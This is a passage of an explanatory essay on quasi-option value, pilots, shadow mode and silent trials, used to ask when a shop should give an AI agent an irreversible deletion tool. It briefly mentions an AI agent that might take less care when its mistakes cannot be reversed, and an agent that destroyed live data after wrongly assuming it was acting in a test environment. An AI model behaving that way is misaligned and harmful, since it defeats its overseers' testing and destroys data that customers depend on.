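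Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the worth of holding back:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V∗(0).

Option value is the extra worth of not committing irreversibly now, because the government can still change its decision based on what it learns later. It can't be negative, since the government can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

### The shop's decision

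Suppose the shop's owner is deciding whether to give the agent full powers, including the deletion tool. In this made-up example, full powers earn €10,000 in the first period. In the second period, they earn €40,000 if the agent turns out to be sound, which has a probability of 0.6, and lose €50,000 if it turns out to be unsound, which has a probability of 0.4. Holding back earns nothing extra in either period.

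| Plan | If the agent is sound (0.6) | If it is unsound (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant full powers now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 14 |
| Hold back, learn nothing, then grant them | 40 | −50 | 4 |
| Hold back, learn the truth, then decide | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| Never grant them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting full powers now is worth 14. Waiting is worth 4 to an owner who expects to learn nothing and 24 to an owner who will know the truth by the second period. The first owner therefore grants full powers now and the second waits, even though the odds and the stakes are the same for both. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 24 − 4 = 20. It equals the expected loss from a 0.4 chance of losing 50, which an owner can avoid by waiting and learning the truth.

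Arrow and Fisher originally presented the quantity as a subsidy, according to Fisher and Krutilla. If the owner who ignores future learning were paid 20 to hold back, that owner would compare 24 with 14 and make the right choice. An owner who already expects to learn doesn't need the subsidy, and the OECD chapter quotes a textbook that calls the calculation redundant for anyone who plans this way. Adding 20 to the 24 would count the benefit of learning twice.

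The owner can easily turn the tool off, so granting it full powers is irreversible in the example only if the loss comes from deletions that the agent has already made. By the second period an unsound agent has erased records that the shop needs, and the loss of 50 follows even if the owner then turns the tool off. If turning it off prevented the whole loss, granting full powers at once would be worth 10 + 24 = 34, and there would be no case for waiting. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) likewise separates physical from economic irreversibility. Someone could convert a steel mill beside a lake into a bowling alley, but the decision to build the mill is still economically irreversible if the conversion would never pay.

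In the shop's case, waiting is right as long as the 10 that the owner gives up in the first period is less than the quasi-option value of 20. If full powers earned 25 in the first period, granting them now would be worth 29 and the owner should go ahead, though quasi-option value would still be 20. Bernanke (1980) gives a similar rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, where a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth.

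Fisher and Hanemann applied the land version to the wild corn, using partly hypothetical figures. They gave preservation only a one-in-four chance of yielding any future benefit, and put its expected future benefit at $0.763 billion, compared with $3.111 billion for development. Quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. Development was therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the possibility of learning more later would have accepted any excess.

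Economists have rarely estimated option value for real decisions, and their estimates vary. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Corrigan and colleagues, by contrast, surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa and estimated that the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average.

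### Two other meanings of option value

The name "quasi-option value" exists because "option value", a term Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, already meant something else. A person who might visit a wilderness one day may pay something now to be sure it will still be there. Later economists defined option value as the difference between the most that person would pay for this assurance and the benefit they can expect from visiting.

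Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traces this difference to risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected benefit for more certainty. The difference works like an insurance premium, but it can be negative, since preserving a valley may bring its own risks, such as floods or power failures that a dam would have prevented. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. The shop's owner cared only about averages and still had reason to wait. A risk-averse owner might have a second, separate reason.

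In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm that can postpone an irreversible investment to someone who holds a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing now uses up the firm's option to wait. They measured the value of that option by comparing a firm that may wait with one that must invest now or never.

A shop owner who must choose now or never gets 14, the better of 14 and 0. An owner who can wait and learn gets 24, the better of 14 and 24. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 24 − 14 = 10, half the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has held back, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of holding back when learning is possible. The net value is lower here because it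 accounts for what the owner gives up by not granting full powers today.

Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were equivalent. The proof subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from that of the best plan with learning, then cancelled the terms they seemed to share. The cancellation works if the owner would hold back in both cases. But the shop's owner grants full powers without learning and holds back with it, so the subtraction gives 24 − 14 = 10, while the formula left after cancelling gives 20. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the equivalence holds only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point that year.

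That paper reworks Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will go to 100 or 300, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth 600, committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, and quasi-option value is 773 − 545, which is 227 using unrounded inputs. The paper recommends the Dixit–Pindyck value for practical decisions because quasi-option value doesn't depend on how much the investor would earn by starting at once.

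The shop's owner can reach the right decision by using either number correctly. The Dixit–Pindyck value already includes the cost of waiting, so any positive figure favours delay. Quasi-option value leaves that cost out, so the owner still has to compare it with the 10 forgone. Writers also define quasi-option value differently, so readers have to check which definition is in use. The OECD chapter uses the term for the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments, which is 10 for the shop.

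### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

So far the owner has faced an all-or-nothing choice, but in practice the owner could let the agent handle a tenth of the deletion requests, or half. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the conclusions need modifying when development is a matter of degree. Fisher and Krutilla offer a partial solution, which is to divide the land into plots and apply the argument to each one. This works if the value of developing one plot doesn't depend on what happens to the others. The shop could treat batches of deletions as plots, but they would not be independent if one scandal over lost data could drive away customers everywhere.

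The prospect of learning more later tends to favour the more flexible choice, a tendency economists call the irreversibility effect. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that this effect can fail. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates his test. The test uses the amount that one more unit of x, the size of the first-period choice, adds to the value of the best second-period decision. Better information never raises the best x if this amount is a concave function of what the decision-maker believes by the second period, and never lowers it if the function is convex.

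Better information spreads beliefs out by making the decision-maker surer one way or the other. This lowers the average of a concave function of those beliefs and raises the average of a convex one. The test doesn't refer to irreversibility, so its result can support the flexible choice or count against it.

In Epstein's savings example, a person divides some wealth between spending and saving over three periods. The return on the second period's savings is unknown, but the person will learn something about it before deciding how much to save then. The prospect of learning makes the person save more at the start if they are willing to move spending from one period to another, since a larger fund lets them take advantage of a high return. A person who wants steady spending saves less, even though savings keep choices open and money already spent is gone. Information will let them divide later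 spending better, and they take some of that gain in advance.

Narain and colleagues accept this failure but consider it a special case that depends on people caring about the balance between periods as well as the total. They dispute another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can lead the firm to buy more or fewer machines, which Epstein took as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that the most flexible number of machines also varies. A small stock gives the firm the widest range of possible output when workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does when they can't. Better information therefore moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases.

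That restores the effect for the firm, but only once someone has worked out which choice is more flexible. A shop that can leave deletions to staff fairly clearly keeps more choices open by leaving the tool off, but in climate policy it is much less clear which choice does so.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The OECD chapter identifies two irreversible effects in climate policy, one from cutting emissions now and one from waiting, so neither choice keeps every option open. A government that cuts emissions now may sink money into equipment with no other use, and can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. If it waits, more greenhouse gas builds up, and it can't undo the resulting warming if the damage turns out to be severe.

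Some economists had argued from the irreversibility effect that governments should cut emissions more today if they expect to learn more about the damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so the conclusion doesn't follow from Epstein's analysis. They then adapted an empirical model, and for most of the values they tried, the best level of cuts today was lower with the prospect of learning than without it, though not necessarily low.

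Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper deals with harm from failing to act. A government can build a treatment plant to keep pollution out of a lake, or put it off. If it waits too long, another fish may take over the place of the trout, and the trout may never recover even after the water is clean. With 1 now standing for controlling the pollution and 0 for leaving it alone, they measure how learning changes the case for control by

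[V̂(1) − V∗(1)] − [V̂(0) − V∗(0)].

Each bracket is the value of later information to a government that has made the corresponding first choice. In the original land problem, the bracket for developing was zero because later information was useless once the land was developed. Here both brackets can be positive, and either can be larger.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if the government expects that, unless it controls pollution then, control will never be worthwhile later. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting immediately. If the damage becomes irreversible only later, the result is ambiguous, because the government can wait, learn something and still act in time. They suspect that learning will usually favour control, but leave the question to case studies.

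Delay can do permanent harm in a hospital as well. Suppose doctors leave a reliable warning system switched off for a year while they study it. If it would have caught some patients' illnesses in time, nobody can go back and treat those patients earlier. The doctors may still be right to wait, since they don't yet know that the system is reliable, but they have to weigh the harm that waiting could do.

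A delay may also harm the shop's customers. If staff fall months behind on deletion requests and a thief copies the customer database in the meantime, nobody can recall the copies. Suppose the expected harm from this in the first period is 12, in the same units as before. Holding back and learning is then worth 24 − 12 = 12, which is less than 14, so the owner should grant full powers now. With only 50 deletion requests a month, staff can probably keep up, and the harm should be much smaller. A business that receives 50,000 a month would have to estimate the harm for itself.

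### How good the information has to be

All these calculations assume that the owner knows the truth about the agent by the second period. The model doesn't explain how θ becomes known. Botanists might survey the land, but the shop's owner has only the record of a trial, which may be misleading.

Suppose the trial gives a verdict of "sound" or "unsound" that is right with probability q, whichever is true. If the owner grants full powers only after a favourable verdict, holding back is worth

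0.6 × q × 40 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 50 = 44q − 20.

A perfect trial gives the 24 in the table. A trial that is right 80% of the time gives 15.2, barely more than the 14 from granting full powers immediately. At 75% it gives 13, so the owner would do better to grant full powers immediately. The two options break even when the trial is right about 77% of the time.

However, an unreliable trial doesn't always favour going ahead. If the agent had a 0.6 chance of being unsound instead of 0.4, granting full powers now would lose 4 on average. An owner who could learn nothing useful should then leave the deletion tool off permanently.

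The verdict must also be able to change the owner's decision. Graham-Tomasi's proof requires that both good and bad news be possible. If every possible finding would lead to the same decision, quasi-option value is zero. An owner who has already promised investors that the deletion tool will go live in March, whatever the trial shows, gives up the first period's earnings and gets no option value in return.

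The owner can therefore use the argument to decide when to commit, given the odds, the stakes, the losses from delay and the quality of the information, but not to work out which trial would provide that information. A month of answers, refunds and account closures might predict how the agent handles deletions 95% of the time or little better than chance, and the owner needs to know which before deciding that the month is worth waiting for.

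## When only the irreversible action yields the information

An oil company will probably have to drill to learn whether the rock off the California coast holds enough oil to be worth pumping. If it leaves the seabed alone for ten years, it may know no more than it does today. The argument for keeping choices open assumes that information arrives whichever option the decision-maker takes first, so it doesn't fit this case.

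Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984) and Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984) made this point independently. Miller and Lad objected, in Graham-Tomasi's summary, that the amount a government learns may depend on how much it extracts. Freeman took an extreme case, in which a government learns nothing if it leaves all the land alone and everything as soon as it develops any part, however small. Attanasi and Montesano's *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (2011) explains that the government should then either develop all the land at once or develop the smallest possible piece and wait for the result.

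Fisher and Hanemann (1987), in *Quasi-option value: Some misconceptions dispelled*, agreed that if only development can supply the information, the case for some development is stronger. Showing this, they wrote, "surely requires no algebra." They called this situation dependent learning. In the original case, independent learning, the information comes from elsewhere.

Their defence was that independent learning is more common. An oil company is unsure what development will yield, and learns this by drilling. A government deciding whether to clear a forest is more often unsure what the forest is worth, and biologists can study its plants without felling any trees. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving. Still, some later work gave the exception little attention. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, explicitly set aside information that someone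 has to seek out.

Fisher and Hanemann reduced the dispute to two questions of fact: whether development is the only source of the information, and how much development is needed to get it. On the first question, the shop's case looks more like the oil well than the forest, because the most direct way for the owner to find out how the agent deletes data is to let it delete some. But the owner can copy the database, unlike an oilfield, and test the agent on the copy.

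### The value of the shop's trial

In the shop example, waiting was worth 24 (in thousands of euros) to an owner who would learn the truth about the agent by the second period, and 4 to an owner who would learn nothing. Suppose a reversible trial reveals the truth about full powers with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. (In the previous calculation q was the accuracy of a verdict that could be wrong. This trial never misleads, but it may be silent.) The trial is worth

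24q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 20q.

Granting full powers now is worth 14, so the trial is better only if 20q exceeds 10, that is, if q exceeds 0.5.

The owner could instead run an irreversible pilot, giving the agent full powers over 5% of cases. Assume for now that the pilot is certain to reveal the truth. It earns 5% of the first period's 10, which is 0.5. If the agent is sound, the owner extends its powers and earns 40 in the second period. If it is unsound, the owner withdraws them but still bears 5% of the loss of 50, which is 2.5. The pilot is worth

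0.5 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 23.5.

The reversible trial is worth 4 + 20q, where q is the probability that it reveals the truth. The pilot is worth 23.5, so the trial is better only if q exceeds 0.975. A trial that always revealed the truth would be worth 24, only 0.5 more than the pilot, and a 2.5% chance of learning nothing would eliminate that difference.

However, the comparison is unfair to the reversible trial because it assumes that the pilot always catches a faulty agent. The shop gets 50 deletion requests a month, so a month's pilot on 5% of cases would include two or three. If the agent wrongly deletes one customer in ten, it still has a 73% chance of getting three deletions out of three right. A year's pilot would include about 30 deletions, and the chance of no errors would fall to 4%.

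Let r be the probability that the pilot reveals the truth. If it reveals nothing, the owner has earned 0.5 and then grants full powers, which are worth 4. The pilot is therefore worth 23.5r + 4.5(1 − r), or 4.5 + 19r. This is close to the reversible trial's 4 + 20q. On these figures, the owner should pick whichever test is more likely to reveal the truth.

### What makes q high or low for an agent

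q is high when the mistakes that matter in deletions also turn up in the other jobs. Suppose the agent's main weakness is that it confuses customers with the same name. It will then refund the wrong people and close the wrong accounts too, and a month with 800 refunds and 150 closures should expose the problem, provided that staff hear about the mistakes.

q is low when the weakness affects only deletion. The agent may not know which invoices the shop has to keep for the tax authorities, or it may read "please delete my old address" as a request to erase everything. Refunds won't expose either problem, however many the agent makes. q will also be low if the agent takes more or less care depending on whether staff can reverse its mistakes.

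The owner can raise the chance of learning the truth by adding tests on an isolated copy of the shop's systems. These tests are the equivalent of the biologists' research and can show whether the agent picks the right records to delete. They would be less likely to catch the kind of mistake that destroyed PocketOS's live data, where the agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, because on an isolated copy that guess is correct.

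An owner may also fail to notice that the trial has revealed nothing. A record of 9,950 requests with few mistakes looks reassuring, even if it contains no information about deletions. In this example, misreading the record doesn't change the decision, since an owner with no information would grant full powers anyway. But if the agent had a 0.6 chance of being unsound, an owner who granted full powers because of the record would lose 14 on average.

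### How large the commitment has to be

If a pilot of any size reveals the truth, a pilot that covers a share s of cases is worth 24 − 10s. This value is highest when s is as small as possible, which is Freeman's result. An owner who can learn in no other way should prefer a tiny commitment to none, because learning the truth is worth 20 and a tiny commitment loses almost nothing.

Attanasi and Montesano studied a more gradual case, in which the chance of learning the truth rises in proportion to the amount developed. Suppose that a pilot on a tenth of the shop's cases has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the truth, a pilot on half has an even chance, and so on. A pilot of size s is then worth

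s(24 − 10s) + (1 − s)(4 + 10s) = 4 + 30s − 20s².

The best size is s = 0.75, at which the pilot is worth 15.25. The 5% pilot is now worth only 5.45, compared with 14 for granting full powers at once. So a small irreversible pilot makes sense only if the first few cases provide most of the information, no reversible test would provide it equally well, and a bad result would stop the rollout.

Learning by doing can nevertheless make a decision-maker more cautious. An owner who has no other source of information gives the agent all the cases today if doing so teaches the owner nothing. If the owner can learn from the cases the agent handles, the owner holds back a quarter of them under the gradual assumption and nearly all under Freeman's. Attanasi and Montesano likewise found that the chance to learn from development can lead a government to preserve more land than it would if it relied on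 outside research alone.

### A loss that does not shrink with the pilot

So far a smaller pilot has meant a smaller loss, but some harms don't scale this way. If one wrongful deletion is enough to bring in the regulator or the newspapers, the shop may lose about the same whether the agent was handling 5% of cases or all of them.

Suppose that any irreversible use of an unsound agent causes a lump-sum loss L, whatever the scale. The agent has a 0.4 chance of being unsound, so the pilot is worth 23.5 − 0.4L, again assuming that it is sure to reveal whether the agent is sound. Granting full powers immediately is worth 14 − 0.4L, which is still less than the pilot.

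The reversible trial doesn't cause the loss itself. Suppose q is 0.5. Half the time the trial reveals the truth, which is worth 24. The other half, it reveals nothing and the owner has to choose between granting full powers, now worth 4 − 0.4L, and never granting them, worth 0. Once L is more than 10, never granting them is better. The trial is then worth

0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 0 = 12.

The pilot is worth more than the trial when 23.5 − 0.4L is greater than 12, which means L is below 28.75. (If L is below 10, the trial is worth 14 − 0.2L instead of 12, but the pilot is still worth more.) The threshold is therefore €28,750, a little over half of what the shop would lose by giving an unsound agent full powers. The same steps give the threshold for other values of q.

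| Chance q that the reversible trial reveals the truth | The irreversible pilot wins while L is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.75 |
| 0.25 | 43.75 |
| 0.5 | 28.75 |
| 0.75 | 13.75 |
| 0.9 | about 4.2 |
| 0.975 | 0 |

The top row describes a reversible trial that reveals nothing. If L is above 58.75, the pilot is worse than even that trial, because the owner would do better never to give the agent full powers. A shop might never face a lump-sum loss that large, but a hospital or a power company easily could. Limiting the losses from a pilot would help only if it also limited L.

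### Deliberate disturbance in fisheries

Fisheries managers have long had to decide whether to disturb a system to learn about it. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways of learning from management. A manager who works by trial and error starts with more or less haphazard choices and later sticks to those that gave better results. A passive manager builds the single best model from past data and acts as if it were true. An active adaptive manager considers several models and chooses a policy partly to learn which one is right. Rist, Campbell and Frost complain in *Adaptive management* that people often use the term "adaptive management" for any management that draws on past experience.

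One of Walters and Holling's objections to the passive approach is that it may never expose a wrong model, because the right and wrong models can predict the same results for as long as the manager follows the passive policy. Similarly, the shop owner can't learn from a trial without deletions what error rate to expect for deletions.

Walters and Holling's leading example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. Several analyses suggested that far more fish should be left to spawn, and that the change could be worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry. Others defended the existing policy. Proving that a larger stock would be more productive required letting the stock grow, and small local experiments couldn't reliably show what would happen across the whole river. Walters and Holling set out the choice in a table of illustrative values. Keeping the current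 policy has a value of 1 whichever side is right. Experimenting has a value of 0.5 if the current stock is already the best size and 2 if a larger one is better. On average, experimenting has the higher value if the chance that a larger stock is better exceeds one in three.

They also report that, in computer models of such decisions, the best policy each year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make "a fairly dramatic and informative experimental disturbance". Minor experiments reduced the catch, and the managers learned little from them. This resembles the shop's gradual case, where a 5% pilot was worse than a large pilot or none.

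The balance changes when a manager has many similar units, such as separate lakes. Walters and Holling gave an example with ten units in which an experimental policy would raise each unit's value from 1 to 1.2 if it worked and cut it to 0.5 if it didn't. A manager who expected to learn nothing would use the policy in every unit if the chance of failure was below 2/7, and in none otherwise. A manager who expected to learn would use it in every unit up to a failure chance of about 0.45, and in fewer and fewer units as the chance rose further. If random changes in the environment affected all the units together, the manager should experiment on fewer of them and give up sooner.

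The lake example assumes that the effects of the experiment don't last beyond a year, and the main loss in the salmon case was a smaller catch for some years. The shop's customers may resemble separate lakes, but the effects of deletions last longer. Active adaptive management is therefore a good argument for accepting some losses to gain information, but these examples don't show that a manager should accept permanent damage.

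One large experiment took place on Australia's North West Shelf. According to FRDC's *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, a summary from the country's fisheries research funder, boats, mainly Taiwanese, trawled the area heavily from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. Sponge catches fell, and cheap species such as lizard fish replaced valuable emperor fish. Keith Sainsbury, a fisheries scientist, calculated that some experimental regimes were worth more than immediately adopting the best policy under any single model of the fishery. Experiments shorter than about five years yielded too little information to be worthwhile, and those longer than about 15 often cost more than the extra information was worth.

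The experiment ran from 1986 to 1991 and divided the area into three zones, according to *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021). The team returned to survey 100 sites in 2017 and found that the region had largely recovered from the foreign trawling. FRDC reports that the experiment achieved its overall aims, but the recovery can't all be credited to it, since Australia also excluded the foreign fleets in 1990 and then imposed tight controls on fishing.

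A disturbance can also be expensive and teach very little. In 1974 Canada began a $300 million programme, which it described as experimental, to increase its salmon. Most of the first-phase money went into large hatcheries. Walters and Holling report that the young fish survived well at first, but that survival at sea then collapsed for fish from several hatcheries. The programme's biologists blamed warm water. When critics pointed out that wild salmon in the same sea had not declined consistently, supporters replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth. The only way to rule this out was to open more hatcheries later and see whether survival declined in the same way, which would have taken at least 25 years.

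### Learners in environments with traps

The owner and the fisheries managers could at least put rough odds on each possibility. Some researchers have gone further and asked for a learning program that is guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in whatever kind of world it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that this guarantee can be ruinous.

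Much work on reinforcement learning assumes that a program can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their program could be in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including one with traps, and the environment never restarts. At each step the program chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

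V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as time goes on. Here h is the history so far, V^π(h) is the future reward that the program can expect from its own policy π, with later rewards counting for less, and V\*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. A program stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if it does as well as anything could in that trap. The guarantee is achievable, at least for a program that doesn't look too far ahead: *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one, called Inq.

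The result also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to almost perfect rewards for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Suppose the program tries some course of action seven times and never again. Its experience is consistent with a world in which the eighth attempt would bring perfect rewards for ever. In that world, the program would permanently fall short of the optimum, so the guarantee would fail. To keep the guarantee, the program has to keep trying every computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

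Some of those attempts are dangerous. If a dangerous attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the program, the program's chance of surviving n such attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. So, with probability 1, the program is either destroyed or ends up with no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because something that acts in the real world can normally destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for programs that become optimal only on average.

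Guaranteeing optimal behaviour requires trying everything. Cohen and colleagues take this as a reason not to want the guarantee in a dangerous world, rather than as an argument for bold trials. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although this meant he might be missing something wonderful for the rest of his life.

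A program that weighs the odds can make the same choice. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the start raises the program's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the program tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103, and further attempts aren't worth the reward they give up.

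The shop's owner is in a much easier position than a program that has to prepare for every computable world. The owner already knows that deletions are permanent, needs a good decision about only one agent in one shop, and has safer ways to learn about that agent. The theorem also describes what happens over unlimited time, so it can't show that any particular dangerous trial is worth the risk. It does mean that an owner who never takes the risk must accept that the deletion tool might have been worth having.

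Cohen and colleagues propose a safer learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over. This guarantee depends on some technical conditions, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor being trusted not to cause the disaster. The staff who handle the shop's 50 deletions a month could serve as mentors. An agent that watched them could learn a good deal about which data to delete and when to refuse, but the owner would still have no record of the agent deleting anything itself.

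## Silent trials in hospitals and what they found

The shop's agent can watch staff handle deletion requests and record what it would have done with each one. Unlike the reversible trial, this use of shadow mode can include all 50 deletion requests a month. The record would show which data the agent would have deleted, but not what happens when it can actually delete data. Researchers have published dozens of silent trials, the hospital version of shadow mode, since 2015.

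### How a silent trial runs

The hospital connects the AI system to the data it would use in practice, such as scans or doctors' notes, as they come in. The system makes a prediction for each patient at about the time staff would need it. Researchers store the prediction where the people treating the patient can't see it, and treatment goes ahead as usual. Once the researchers know what happened to the patient, they compare the outcome with the prediction. They should decide beforehand how high a score counts as a warning, because otherwise they can pick whichever cut-off makes the system look best.

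Hospitals run silent trials because a tool that works well on past records may not work well on new patients. A live feed can also deliver data late or not at all. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that silent running tests whether inputs arrive reliably, whether the system answers fast enough, and whether it would produce more alerts than staff could handle. A tool that works in one hospital may also not work in another, as the researcher Melissa McCradden points out in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

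A silent trial doesn't change anyone's care, so ethics committees may let researchers run it without each patient's consent, as they did for the Toronto and Boston trials described below. The researchers can then include patients who would have refused to take part. A test under Article 60 of the AI Act would usually leave those patients out.

Hiding a good system's warnings can harm patients. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns that this risk complicates both consent and the usual ethical case for a trial.

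### A model that flagged every kidney

Infants with hydronephrosis have one or both kidneys swollen because urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling goes away by itself in some infants, while others need surgery. Doctors typically repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and catheters. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. They hoped it would spare some children the invasive tests and get others to surgery sooner.

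The team measured the model mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The team trained the model on past scans from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, held back a random fifth of them for testing, and got an AUC of 0.90.

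From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model silently on 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. The AUC was 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney. Its sensitivity, the share of kidneys needing surgery that it flagged, was therefore 100%, which would have looked perfect on its own. Its specificity, the share of the other kidneys that it did not flag, was zero.

The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients. Those in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of them had an obstructed right kidney. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG files, but the new scans were PNG files, and using the same preparation steps hadn't removed the difference. When the team saved the new scans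 as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.85 with age and side included and 0.84 without them.

By then the team had tried several repairs on the same 523 scans, so the recovery might not have held on other scans. They retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 with age and side as inputs and 0.92 without them. Specificity was still a little over 50%, compared with 69% in the original test, so the repaired model would have wrongly flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

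The original test couldn't have exposed the fault, because the fifth of the data held back for testing came from the same collection of files as the rest. An agent for the shop could fail in a similar way if the owner tested it on exported orders that put the day before the month and then connected it to a live system that puts the month first. This kind of fault can occur whether or not an action is reversible, and shadow mode would expose it before it harmed any customer.

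The Toronto trial judged the model's predictions by whether the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on the family's wishes, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily and the model had predicted the operation, the trial counted the prediction as correct. The shop would have the same problem if it judged the agent against staff decisions. If a staff member wrongly deleted a customer's data and the agent would have refused, the comparison would count the refusal as a mistake. The owner would need someone to review the disagreements without assuming that the staff were right.

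### Smaller falls on live data

Other silent trials have found smaller drops in performance. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted whether children with heart conditions would stay more than three days. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 0.88 on past records and 0.776 in a six-month silent trial in 2024, which covered 1,052 admissions. They describe the silent results as consistent with the earlier test, but the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to about 22%, a large enough difference to affect a hospital that planned its beds around the first figure.

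A more recent trial tested a system built from language models. Cancer immunotherapy can make the immune system attack healthy organs, and up to 40% of patients on one common class of these drugs have such side effects. Doctors often record them only in free text, so finding them means reading the notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built to do this. It checks each note for six side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart muscle, and labels how severe each one is, whether the doctor blames the drug, and how certain the doctor seems.

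The system's F1 score combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that it flags, and a perfect score is 1. On 263 past notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. From May to July 2025, it ran silently at a Boston health system. Each morning it processed new notes about patients who had received these drugs within the past year, 884 notes in all. Its yes-or-no scores in the silent trial were 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

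The detection score of 0.92 and the silent-trial score of 0.72 aren't directly comparable. The first covers only whether a side effect was present, while the second pools yes-or-no versions of the labels for severity, cause and certainty. Still, the labels for cause and certainty had scored 0.92 and 0.93 for current events on the past notes, so pooling probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Gallifant and colleagues conclude that performance fell, and they attribute this to newer note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases, though the trial couldn't separate these causes.

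Some of the gap may also come from the labels used to score the system. An oncologist and a trained research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, but the assistant labelled the other 782 alone. The labels also describe only what the notes contained, so if a doctor missed a side effect and wrote nothing about it, the system counted as correct when it reported nothing. The team didn't measure whether patients would have got treatment sooner.

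This trial lost very little by running silently, because the system only reads. It is "agentic" in that it divides the reading among several calls to a language model, runs some steps three times and uses another call to settle disagreements. Every step relies on existing notes, and the system doesn't question the patient or order a blood test. The shop's agent would often need a customer's reply, which shadow mode can't supply. The Boston result is therefore good evidence of how well such a system reads live records, but weak evidence of how an agent would complete a task.

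### What silent trials usually measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) covered studies published from 2015 to 2025. The search found 891 articles, of which 75 met the review's criteria. The great majority reported technical scores such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against the clinical truth on site, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked.

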